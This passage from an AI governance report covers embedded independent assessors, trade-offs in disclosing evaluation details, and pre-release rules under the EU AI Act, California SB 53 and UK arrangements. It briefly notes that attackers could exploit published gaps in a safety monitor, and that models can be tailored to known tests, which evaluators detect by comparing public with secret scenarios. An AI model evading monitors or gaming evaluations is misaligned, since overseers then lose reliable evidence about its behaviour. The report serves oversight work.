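Charnock and colleagues' answer is a set of terms that both sides agree on beforehand:

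- Assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- They get whatever information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.
- The company may remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings it dislikes, and the assessors tell readers if a removal affects the conclusions.
- Serious concerns go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody deals with them.

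The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds that AI companies should not own the assessors, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. More than 100 people signed it.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded assessors. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

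### The costs of disclosure

A company's training methods are valuable, and an assessor may come across secrets that have nothing to do with the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures familiar from other industries, such as supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These measures do little to ease a company's fear that an assessor will find something embarrassing or illegal, and finding such things is one of the main reasons to have assessors.

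Security is a better reason for secrecy, because attackers can use a published list of the exact kinds of attack a company's monitor misses. The company can usually publish the share of attacks the monitor missed without that danger, and show the details only to assessors. Outside access can also expose personal data, and researchers may face lawsuits for breaking a service's terms, as NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* points out.

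Published tests also become less reliable over time. According to Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, questions and answers leak into training data, and even developers who avoid this may tailor their models to a known test. To detect this, an evaluator can publish half of its scenarios and keep the other half secret. If the two halves are equally difficult and a model behaves well in 96 percent of the public scenarios but 78 percent of the secret ones, the public score overstates how well the model behaves.

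The evaluator has to run its secret test scenarios on the developer's computers, where the developer could read them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests need to be kept private. Until there is a convenient technical way to do this, evaluators will have to keep writing new scenarios.

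None of these drawbacks justifies withholding everything. A company can publish its methods and overall results, show sensitive details to assessors, and keep the model's weights private.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, though many do not apply yet. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include emergency patient triage and judging whether someone is creditworthy. Both the hospital and the bank would therefore have to pay attention to three articles in particular:

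- **Article 9, risk management.** Developers must identify foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. They must first try to remove or reduce risks through design, then add safeguards, and then inform and train users. This is close to the order of preference in the US military standard. They must also test the system before release against measures chosen in advance.
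- **Article 13, transparency.** Users such as the hospital must receive instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks, and must be able to interpret its output.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data and deliberately altered inputs.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for others. The amendment did not change the content of the risk management duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who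 think it demands the right amount have reason to object to the delay instead, because a hospital can now use a triage model for another year without meeting these requirements.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

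Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary GPAI Code of Practice. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, who should have "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". It also requires a company to decide who owns each risk, who oversees and monitors it, and who checks that the arrangement works, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a typical AI developer and found responsibilities of this kind missing from public documents.

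California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The law lets each company choose its own methods and thresholds, so a company with a weak framework can comply. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows the law.

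The UK has no law specifically for the most capable AI models. The table compares what each place requires.

| | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California, large developers | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Required | Required, by the company's own methods | Voluntary |
| Use outside evaluators | Generally expected under the voluntary code | Disclose how far they took part | Voluntary |
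| Get government approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for governing AI. Most concern the period before release. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. The government cannot demand access to a model, require evidence of its safety or stop its release. No independent body has to verify a company's safety claims, and there are too few controls on training, internal use and irreversible releases. The remaining gaps are the lack of compulsory incident reporting and weak arrangements for compensation and whistleblowers.

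The UK AI Security Institute tests many models before release, but only because companies let it. If its assessment differs from a company's, it cannot make the company act.

The government has preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", as the minister told Parliament in April (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That could work for a triage product, which a health regulator can examine in a hospital, but it would not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

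The committee wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse. But most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, so the committee has also asked for evidence on a global safety convention, which the UK could pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027.
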